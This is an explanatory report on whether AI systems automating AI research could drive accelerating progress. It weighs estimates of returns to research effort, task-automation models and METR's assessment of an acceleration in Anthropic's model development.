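The figures also depend on whose work counts as research effort. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a design feature that came to language models from computer vision. Counting only language papers leaves out the work behind it, while counting all AI papers includes much that never helped language models. Data from OpenAI alone leave out the academic research that the company builds on. That research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise r.

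Efficiency is hard to define too. Most estimates for AI measure training efficiency, which is how little computation it takes to train a model to a given standard. The number of AI researchers a lab can run depends instead on how much computation a finished model uses. Forethought reckons that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the computation needed to run a model by a factor of only two to four. Counting only gains in running efficiency, it puts r between 1 and 2 before adjusting for a fixed number of chips. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows how to convert better training into an equivalent number of researchers.

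Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress might come from better data rather than better algorithms. AI systems doing the research could perhaps produce better data faster than people do, but how quickly people found new algorithms would be a poor guide to how quickly AI systems could improve the data.

Even a correct estimate of r might not apply to a takeoff. Economists developed the growth law for economies in which effort and productivity rise by a few percent a year, whereas a takeoff would multiply research effort many times within a few years. The law also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that enough of them could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though some discoveries can't be made until earlier ones have been.

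### How big and how fast?

Forethought put its estimates into a simulation of a lab that has just automated all of its research. The lab replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Humans no longer cause delays, and the lab gets no new chips. Forethought gives about a 60 percent chance that the lab would make at least three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would make at least ten. The chance of making at least three years of progress within four months is about 40 percent, and the chance of at least ten is about 10 percent. A year of progress means a year at the recent overall rate, including the gains from added computing power.

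Two assumptions matter as much as r. One is the immediate jump in the pace of software progress, which Forethought estimates at between 2-fold and 32-fold, with a median of 8-fold. The growth law gives a 15-fold jump. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress only 2.8-fold, because they duplicate one another's work and share the same chips. Having each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by another 5.5. Forethought chose a lower median partly because less capable AI may already have made the easier improvements.

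The other assumption is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Forethought estimates between a millionfold and ten quadrillionfold (10¹⁶). This range combines a guess that the first fully automated researchers will take about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning with guesses about how far AI could surpass the brain's efficiency. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software approaches the limit.

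With the median values, most of the speed comes from the initial jump, which makes software progress eight times as fast from the first day. Since Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, a year at that pace would bring four years of overall progress even if r were exactly 1. At an r of 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before, and r soon starts to fall toward 1. The 60 percent figure is therefore mostly a judgment about what a sudden abundance of researchers could do. The figure for ten years of progress in one year depends much more on r and on distant limits, because the lab would probably need sustained acceleration as well.

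Forethought also ran a version in which AI takes over research gradually and speeds up software progress as it does so. The chance of fitting at least three years of progress into one year barely changes, but the chance of fitting in at least ten rises to about 30 percent, mainly because this version starts further from the limits and with a higher r. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and doesn't have much confidence in the specific numbers.

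Chan and colleagues make a simpler calculation. They use the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, without lowering it to account for fixed compute. They start with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, about today's rate, and find that progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

Their average for λ is 1.4, however, which means doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace. That is hard to believe if researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work. With Forethought's value of 0.6 for λ and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years. But Chan and colleagues leave out any initial jump from the arrival of millions of AI researchers, and including one would shorten that time.

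### What experiments could settle

Ho and Whitfill conclude that more statistics on the same historical data will add little, and that experiments are now the best way to make progress. They propose three kinds:

- **Data and algorithms.** Researchers could measure how much software progress comes from better training data by controlling which data and which algorithms each model uses. If most of it comes from data, Ho and Whitfill would think a takeoff less likely.
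- **Compute budgets.** Like Cunningham and colleagues, they suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power, then comparing the number of useful innovations.
- **Scale.** Researchers could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, a lab could learn much more from a fixed stock of chips.

Ho and Whitfill don't expect these experiments to resolve everything. Testing an algorithm at the scale of a leading model takes as much computing power as training one, so only a few companies could do it. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor. Those figures would replace some of the guesses in the existing estimates.

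AI agents also allow a more direct test. A lab could give a group of agents a fixed number of chips and a training method to improve, then record how much agent work each doubling of efficiency takes. If each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, r is above 1 for that problem. A low r would be hard to interpret, because a small problem might run out of possible improvements much sooner than AI research as a whole. A high r, repeated on many problems, would be better evidence for a takeoff than any of the historical estimates.

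## Can the loop sustain itself while people still do some tasks?

Those estimates of r apply to a lab in which AI does all the research. Forethought also starts its analysis at that point, but no lab has reached it. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI finds that progress could keep accelerating before then with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers, even if people always keep some of the tasks. But AI would have to take over new tasks fast enough and get cheaper to run fast enough.

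### Capability and efficiency

The usual growth law treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that, under this law, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible, so he divides research into many tasks. Extra copies of a weak AI then help only with the tasks it can do.

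In Tadepalli's model, AI progress increases research in two ways. It raises "capability", the share of tasks that are automated (α), and "efficiency", the amount of work a chip does on tasks AI can already perform. He uses these words slightly differently from usual. If a model that can already write code starts writing better code at the same cost, he counts that as a gain in efficiency rather than capability.

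Efficiency multiplied by the number of chips gives the lab's AI labor, X, measured in equivalent human researchers. The lab also has L people. The tasks are complements, and the lab divides people and chips among them to get as much research as it can. Its output can't exceed either of these limits:

- **Total labor:** L + X
- **The ceiling set by human tasks:** L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

The table applies the model at σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, and shows research output as a multiple of what the people would produce alone.

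| AI labor compared with human labor | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |

Suppose AI gets cheaper but learns no new tasks, and people still do half of the tasks. A hundredfold increase in AI labor, from 10 to 1,000 times human labor, then raises research only from 4.3 to 5.8 times its old level, because the remaining human tasks hold back the rest.

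Now suppose AI keeps learning new tasks but each chip does no more work than before. As automation goes from 50 to 90 percent, research rises from 4.3 to 11 times its old level, which is the sum of ten units of AI labor and one of human labor. It then stops rising. The lab has to spread the same AI labor over more tasks, and by 99 percent each task gets so little that people go back to helping with tasks that AI can do.

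Progress at either lab would slow, because ideas keep getting harder to find while research effort stays about the same. The large numbers in the table require both more automation and more AI labor.

### The two conditions

Tadepalli keeps the growth law from the previous section but uses research output as the effort. The exponent λ again allows for duplicated effort, and β for ideas getting harder to find. A 1 percent rise in the level of AI technology makes AI labor η percent more efficient and shrinks the human share of tasks by μ percent. Progress keeps accelerating if, and only if, both of these are true:

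efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

For the loop to sustain itself, each doubling of cumulative research effort has to more than double both the AI labor that the same chips supply and the ceiling set by human tasks. In the long run, the lower of these two returns determines how progress changes. The first, the efficiency return, is the r of a fully automated lab when r is measured by how efficiently models run. Partial automation therefore keeps the condition for full automation and adds one about human tasks.

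The human share of tasks never reaches zero in this model, but the loop can sustain itself as long as that share shrinks fast enough. At σ = 0.61, the ceiling doubles whenever the human share falls by 24 percent, for example from 50 percent of tasks to 38, or from 2 percent to 1.5. At σ = 0.25, the value that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software developers, the share has to fall by 41 percent for the ceiling to double.

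The ceiling rises partly because people move to the tasks that are left. When 1 percent of tasks remain, each has 100 times as many people as at first, and in the model this means 100 times as much work. This overstates the gain for a task like choosing the next flagship training run, which 100 people won't do 100 times as well or as fast as one person. If the extra people added nothing, capability returns would have to be multiplied by σ, which would lower them by about 40 percent if σ is 0.61 and by 75 percent if σ is 0.25.

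The model also assumes that the human share keeps shrinking without limit, at the same rate relative to technology. If AI never learned the last 5 percent of tasks, research could not exceed about 2,200 times its human-only level at σ = 0.61, or 54 times at σ = 0.25. Acceleration would eventually stop, but a lab doing even 50 times as much research could change a great deal before then. The conditions describe the long run, so they can't be used to predict when acceleration would begin or how much progress would come before it ended.

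### What the calibration finds

Nobody can observe λ, η, μ and β separately, so Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns from growth rates, as others have done for r. He estimates that each year AI software gets about 2.5 times as efficient and the staff of leading labs grows about 2.4-fold. The natural logarithms of these growth factors are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

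Tadepalli measures capability with METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person takes. The horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. These figures give capability returns of 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research effort would cut the human share by a factor of 2.5 and raise the ceiling about 11-fold, and a twofold rise would be enough for the loop to sustain itself.

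He then ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs.

| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 percent of the simulations. In 37 percent, only the capability condition held, so slow efficiency progress prevented the takeoff. Only the efficiency condition held in 7 percent, and neither held in another 7 percent.

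The 49 percent is the share of simulations that meet the conditions when Tadepalli draws the inputs from ranges meant to span the published evidence. He stresses that it is not the probability of a takeoff, and other reasonable ranges would give a different share. With efficiency returns so close to 1, small changes matter a lot. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced a takeoff, but 85 percent in the fastest fifth did.

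The simulations also don't cover uncertainty about the model itself. They leave out experiment compute, which could stop a takeoff. They also leave out full automation, and they count an AI with better research taste than any person only as more efficient at that task. Both of these choices could make a takeoff look less likely than it is. The result is better evidence that a takeoff is possible while people still do some tasks than for any particular odds.

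### Can task length measure automation?

No public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. To estimate the automated share from task length, Tadepalli assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. To estimate how much research work consists of long tasks, he takes 96 of METR's test tasks that people have completed under timed conditions and fits a curve to those longer than four hours.

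Only 15 tasks are that long, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If he starts the curve at one hour instead, each doubling of the horizon automates 30 percent of the remaining work rather than 60 percent, and capability returns fall from 3.45 to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero has almost the same effect. Either change alone leaves the condition satisfied, but together they lower the returns to about 0.5.

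Thomas Kwa, who helped develop the time horizon, warned in a January 2026 note for METR that doubling it doesn't double the degree of automation. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to fix. Some tasks are also worth handing to AI only if it succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. Tadepalli replies that only the growth rate matters, and that the horizons for 50 and 80 percent success have grown equally fast. But Kwa notes that METR's two-parameter curve can't estimate those two horizons fully independently, and that METR's tests are far too small to measure a horizon at 99 percent. The equal growth at 50 and 80 percent is therefore weak evidence about tasks where AI has to be right almost every time.

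The measurements are also getting less certain because the best models now complete most of the tests. In March 2026, METR corrected a modeling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. An error of that size, spread over three years, would change the growth rate by only about 4 percent, so it matters much less than the choice of tasks.

METR's tasks are self-contained, are scored automatically, and require little background knowledge, whereas months-long projects usually involve other people. When METR applied the same method to visual computer use, it found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

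The assumption that longer tasks are harder is weakest for tasks that require judgment. In the interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), both optimists and skeptics distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two participants thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce many. A researcher may need only ten minutes to reject a bad idea that an AI would spend a week testing. An AI that can complete longer tasks could take over that week of testing and still be unable to judge which ideas to reject.

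Anthropic's index of its own work is a more direct measure, though the company hasn't published its list of tasks. Between February and August 2026, the share of work that Claude doesn't lead fell by about a quarter. With Tadepalli's other inputs unchanged, that pace gives capability returns of about 0.8. Six months of data from one company is a poor basis for estimating a growth rate, but the capability condition may be much less certain to hold than the figure of 3.45 suggests.

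### Do falling prices show that AI labor is getting cheaper?

Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the variation in whether Tadepalli's simulations produce a takeoff, compared with 24 percent for learning all the other inputs together. His rate is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to *The Price of Progress* (2025), in which Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues infer efficiency from the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The other three estimates measure how much less computation it takes to train a model.

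Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (September 2026) gives a newer and much higher figure. It finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. The table shows what each estimate would imply for efficiency returns. The last column counts experiment compute as a research input alongside staff, so inputs grow faster and the returns are lower. It doesn't account for that compute no longer growing in a takeoff.

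| Estimate | Gain per year | Efficiency returns, counting staff only | Counting experiment compute too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of open models, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| Training language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| Training image-recognition models | 2.5-fold | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Tadepalli's average | 2.5-fold | 1.07 | 0.80 |
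| Epoch AI's fall in cost, with no adjustment | 13-fold | 2.98 | 2.23 |

A 13-fold gain would settle the efficiency condition, but part of it comes from better chips, which make models cheaper to run. A software-only takeoff can't count on better chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar grows about 49 percent a year. Removing that leaves an almost nine-fold gain. The hardware part may be larger still, because Epoch AI also finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

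Prices also fall when competition forces sellers to accept smaller profits, which doesn't help a lab that runs its own models. Labs can also reduce the compute a model needs to run by using more compute to train it. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more training compute cuts the compute needed for each run about tenfold. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would have to take that extra training compute from its other work.

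The measured fall in prices also depends on the test. Earlier work by Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A small model that cheaply matches a larger model's old benchmark score may not be able to do the same research.

Even so, software would have to explain only about a third of Epoch AI's 13-fold fall, on a logarithmic scale, for efficiency returns to be above 1. That threshold is passed if software makes AI more than 2.4 times as efficient each year. If experiment compute is counted, software would have to explain nearly half of the fall. Epoch AI's figure is therefore a good reason to think that Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency progress is too low, though not that it is five times too low.

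The growth of research labor is less certain than his range suggests. He uses staff at leading labs, which roughly doubles each year. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grows by only about 23 percent a year, and using that rate would put efficiency returns above 4. If the gains in open models come from the whole sector, its staff may be the better comparison.

### Chips and money in the loop

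Slow software progress need not stop the acceleration when labs can buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, treats AI as one part of an economy in which advances in one field help others, and better AI produces more income, which pays for more chips. Chan and colleagues report that fast enough automation of both hardware and software research could in principle cause an explosion even though some tasks are hard to automate. This is consistent with Tadepalli's view that the speed of automation matters more than whether it is complete.

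Acceleration in a larger loop that includes chips is weaker evidence for a software-only takeoff, because software and chip progress can support each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent better software speeds up software progress by 0.6 percent and chip progress by 0.5 percent, while 1 percent better chips speed up chip progress by 0.6 percent and software progress by 0.5 percent. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.6 is less than 1. But when both improve by 1 percent, progress in each speeds up by 1.1 percent, which is more than 1 and therefore enough. The general test combines all such effects into a matrix, and growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1.

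This test requires a lot of data. Cunningham and colleagues say that adding the economic loops means estimating five more elasticities, including how much output rises with AI capabilities and how much research speeds up with more experiment compute. They focus on the software loop partly because the economic loops are slower.

### What to measure at a lab

Cunningham and colleagues don't divide research into tasks. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1:

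- **Return to research.** This is how fast software efficiency grows relative to research effort. They use threefold a year for both, so it is 1.
- **Response of research to capabilities.** This is how much more research a lab does when its models improve.
- **Response of capabilities to software.** This is how much models improve when software gets more efficient. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate a value of 6.5.

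How much research increases with capabilities is the factor they can't estimate well. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index has to increase research by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so that upgrade alone would have had to increase Anthropic's research by about 15 percent.

Past gains seem to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers no clear benefit. If AI now makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as its staff reported, their productivity has risen by an average of 9 percent per point. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times gives 6 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because researchers' work is only one input to research. The fourfold figure also comes from a survey about Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8.

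But an average can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have been worth 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are approaching the threshold.

The threshold depends on how fast software improves, as Tadepalli's result does. Estimates of total software progress range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year. At tenfold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 percent a point, so a gain of 9 percent would already be enough. Because software progress is at least that uncertain, the calculation is only weak evidence that the loop isn't yet sustaining itself.

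Tadepalli can use the historical record because he assumes a particular relationship between tasks, people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues avoid that assumption by measuring how research as a whole responds to better models, but a lab would have to repeat the measurement as its models improved. They suggest a randomized trial in which researchers work with models of different ability. This would include the effects of judgment, checking and waiting, which task length doesn't measure.

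They also warn that Amdahl's law could apply to the software itself. If AI improves only some of the computations used to train a model, progress would speed up briefly and then slow down, unless AI began to improve the others too.

Spending data would provide another check. If a lab divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows how much a little more AI labor would increase its research. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that one point on the index is roughly equivalent to 15 to 30 percent more AI labor. For one point to increase research by 15 percent, AI labor would have to make up between half and all of the research budget. They found no public data on that share at any lab. They think it is still low, despite its rapid growth at OpenAI, and ask labs to publish it along with their spending on staff and experiments.

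## Has research at a frontier lab sped up, and is AI the cause?

Outsiders usually have to infer a lab's pace from its public models and its spending, but in 2026 Anthropic let METR see internal data as well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. People have cited it to claim that progress is faster, that AI made it faster, and that the acceleration will now cause further acceleration. The public evidence that progress is faster is fairly good. The evidence that AI is the cause is weaker, and the prediction of further acceleration rests mostly on extrapolation.

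According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of roughly two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI use for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

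Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The removed evidence includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to disclose which of its findings depended on this evidence. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

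### Is progress faster?

The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so that a model gets more credit for solving a hard benchmark than an easy one, and models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

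The estimate depends a good deal on how METR does the analysis. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR settled on "around twice" but says it wouldn't be surprised if the truth were closer to 1.3 or 3.

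According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), adding the latest internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace. That would be very different from a sustained speedup, because a company can get a one-time jump from an unusually large model.

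The pseudonymous commenter dprkay redrew METR's graph to test such alternatives. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a jump at Mythos fits the data quite well if the slope also becomes 1.63 times as steep. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, the factor is 1.69. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. All of these versions fit within the wide error bars, but they all include some lasting acceleration.

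Anthropic's private figures agree with the index. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the company's public report from August, which described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. These numbers come from the same company as the index, so they aren't independent confirmation, but they make it less likely that the result is an accident of how METR drew its trend lines.

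Progress has sped up on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and usually an answer that a computer can check. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that labs now train models on this kind of task. The index could therefore rise faster than models' usefulness in messier work. In tests of research judgment, the newest models did no better than older ones at choosing between research proposals, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. METR also warns that models are nearing the top scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks. When that happens, differences between models depend on a few remaining hard questions, and the slope becomes harder to measure.

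Still, much of the engineering in AI research is also well specified. Faster progress on such tasks really does change the part of the work that agents already do, even if we can infer little from it about the rest.

### Is AI the cause?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and calls this judgment substantially uncertain. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is much more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR also thinks factors other than AI played a larger role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

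If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80 percent of that is 0.72. AI alone would therefore bring progress to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues took from the report. Most of the reasons for choosing 80 percent rather than, say, 40 percent are redacted.

According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. Anthropic blacked out the explanation another researcher favored, revealing only that it was not AI.

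The blogger nostalgebraist proposed an alternative explanation in November 2026, in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale training in reasoning a year later than OpenAI did. On the public Epoch index, the leading models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. Almost all of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speedup, because agents weren't good enough then.

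This would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, since the largest of them had already sped up. But the timing also fits AI assistance, because Anthropic's code output per person more than tripled between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

Later data should help separate the two explanations. If reasoning training fully explains the speedup, Anthropic's scores should continue along a straight line at the new slope, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance is responsible, the line should get steeper as the agents improve, and OpenAI, which also relies heavily on agents, should speed up a second time. So far nostalgebraist sees one doubling in the pace of improvement at each company and no sign that the pace of the overall frontier has doubled twice.

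The report surprised people who had followed the question closely. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's investigators changed their minds after seeing the evidence, which is some reason to believe the acceleration is real, even though outsiders can't check that evidence.

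### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report. She argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers far more, perhaps tenfold. Her argument has several steps, each with its own assumption.

Overall progress combines growth in training compute with improvements in software. Cotra estimates that for overall progress to double in speed through software alone, software must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The figure is 2.5 if software used to supply two-thirds of progress, since it must now supply five-thirds of the old total, and 3 if it used to supply half, since it must now supply one and a half times the old total. She widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

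Improving software takes both research labor and experiment compute. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important and combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, so progress rises with the square root of labor. For software to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, researchers would then have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 gives a slightly lower range, 3.5 to 7.4.

Researchers would need a larger speed-up if labor is a poorer substitute for experiments than this function assumes. For software to improve 2.5 times as fast, researchers must work 6.25 times as fast in Cotra's version, but nearly 12 times as fast if the elasticity of substitution is 0.7, the value Epoch AI borrowed from American manufacturing. A severe shortage of experiments could make it impossible to double progress through labor alone.

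Cotra then accounts for ideas getting harder to find. At the old pace, steady hiring and growth in compute made up for this. At a faster pace, a lab uses up the easier improvements sooner but can't hire much faster, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She raises her estimate to "maybe" 10 times after several months of acceleration.

That correction could be much larger or smaller than she assumes. Suppose software efficiency normally triples in a year and r is 1.2, Forethought's central estimate. Six months at 2.5 times the normal pace would then double the labor needed, from 6.25 to about 12 times the old amount. A full year would quadruple it, to about 25 times the old amount. The figure of 10 is more plausible if most of the AI-driven acceleration is recent, as dprkay suspects.

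Cotra finds support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say they are getting about 12 times as much done with internal models. These reports are weak evidence, because developers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged their own speed and Greenblatt was skeptical of the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported in March.

Cotra uses a tenfold speed-up to mean that researchers work as though they could think, read and type ten times as fast. That is more than giving each researcher the equivalent of a team of ten, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this speed-up by hiring any number of people.

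Cotra's figure is about four times Kwa's mid-2026 estimate of 2.5. Part of the gap is due to timing, because Kwa used code from the second quarter, while METR's data run to October and include newer internal models. Part is due to scope, because Kwa counted only help with coding. The methods also differ. Kwa estimated the value of what researchers produced. Cotra infers researchers' speed from how fast the models improved, so her estimate also includes anything else that sped up progress, apart from what she attributes to training compute. If the true acceleration was 1.4 rather than 2, or if Anthropic also had many more chips for experiments, much of the gap disappears.

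### How much did extra chips contribute?

Karthik Tadepalli, who had modeled a takeoff with human tasks for GovAI, argues in a reply, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), that a lab has a strong incentive to give its researchers more computing power for experiments when they become more productive. He concludes that AI itself was responsible for less than half of the acceleration.

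He uses Greenblatt's rule, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers three times as productive and experiment compute stays the same, software progress becomes 3^0.55, or 1.83, times as fast. Each additional chip also becomes 1.83 times as valuable to the lab, because there are more good ideas to test. If chips still cost the same, the lab should keep adding them until the value of another chip falls back to its old level, which by the formula happens when compute has also tripled. Progress is then three times as fast, and on a logarithmic scale labor accounts for 55 percent of the gain and compute for 45 percent.

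According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli applies this split to the 80 percent that METR credits to AI, attributing 44 percent to AI and 36 percent to extra research compute. The remaining 20 percent is unexplained. On the index, AI would account for about 0.4 of the extra 0.9, making progress 1.4 times as fast instead of 1.7.

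The table shows how this affects Cotra's inference. The calculation attributes 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and any compute added because of it, and uses Greenblatt's assumption that software previously accounted for two-thirds of progress. It leaves out the correction for ideas getting harder to find.

| Speed-up on the index | After removing the 20 percent due to other causes | Researcher speed-up needed if experiment compute stays on its old trend | Researcher speed-up needed if experiment compute rises in proportion |
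|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 8.7 | 3.3 |

Under METR's central estimate, if compute grew proportionally, researchers need to be only about twice as fast, close to Kwa's figure. Much of the apparent conflict between the code data and METR's assessment may therefore come from assuming that experiment compute stayed on trend.

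There is no public data on whether compute for experiments has grown faster since October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. Comments from Anthropic's researchers support Tadepalli's view. One said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work, and another said that the only remaining bottlenecks were ideas and compute. According to You's analysis, Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year, but this includes chips that serve customers. A steady fourfold rise also wouldn't explain a change in the pace of research, because research compute would have to grow faster than it did before October 2025.

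The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the price of chips stays the same however many the lab wants. Anthropic has to take extra chips from training or from paying customers, or buy them in a tight market. If extra compute gets more expensive, the company adds less of it, and AI accounts for more of the speedup. According to Barlark, the cost of an additional unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute for AI's share of the combined contribution from AI and compute to reach 80 percent. If labor and compute are stronger complements than in Greenblatt's rule, that share stays below 75 percent even when the cost rises fourfold.

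Anthropic might also have been slow to reallocate its compute. But for AI to account for 80 percent of the speedup, the company would have to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year, and Tadepalli would be "shocked" if frontier labs didn't constantly review how they divide their compute. A much larger exponent for labor would also make METR's figure plausible, but companies spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests that labor's exponent is below 0.55.

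Part of the disagreement is about whether to credit AI with the effect of added chips. If Anthropic added chips only because AI had produced more ideas worth testing, it would be fair to credit AI with both the ideas and the chips, and Tadepalli suggests that METR may have done so. But in a software-only takeoff the stock of chips is fixed, so only the acceleration that AI could have achieved without extra compute counts. By his figures, that is less than half of the total.

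A lab could resolve this by publishing how much compute its experiments used each month. Anthropic has proposed that labs report how they allocate compute and gave a snapshot of its own figures, but one snapshot can't show whether the amount used for experiments grew. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

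### Will the acceleration feed itself?

METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, which is the part most relevant to the bottleneck objection. Anthropic can also keep buying chips, so the finding doesn't show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips. METR saw no serious shortage of experiment compute ahead, which Tadepalli attributes to Anthropic's ability to get more.

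Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

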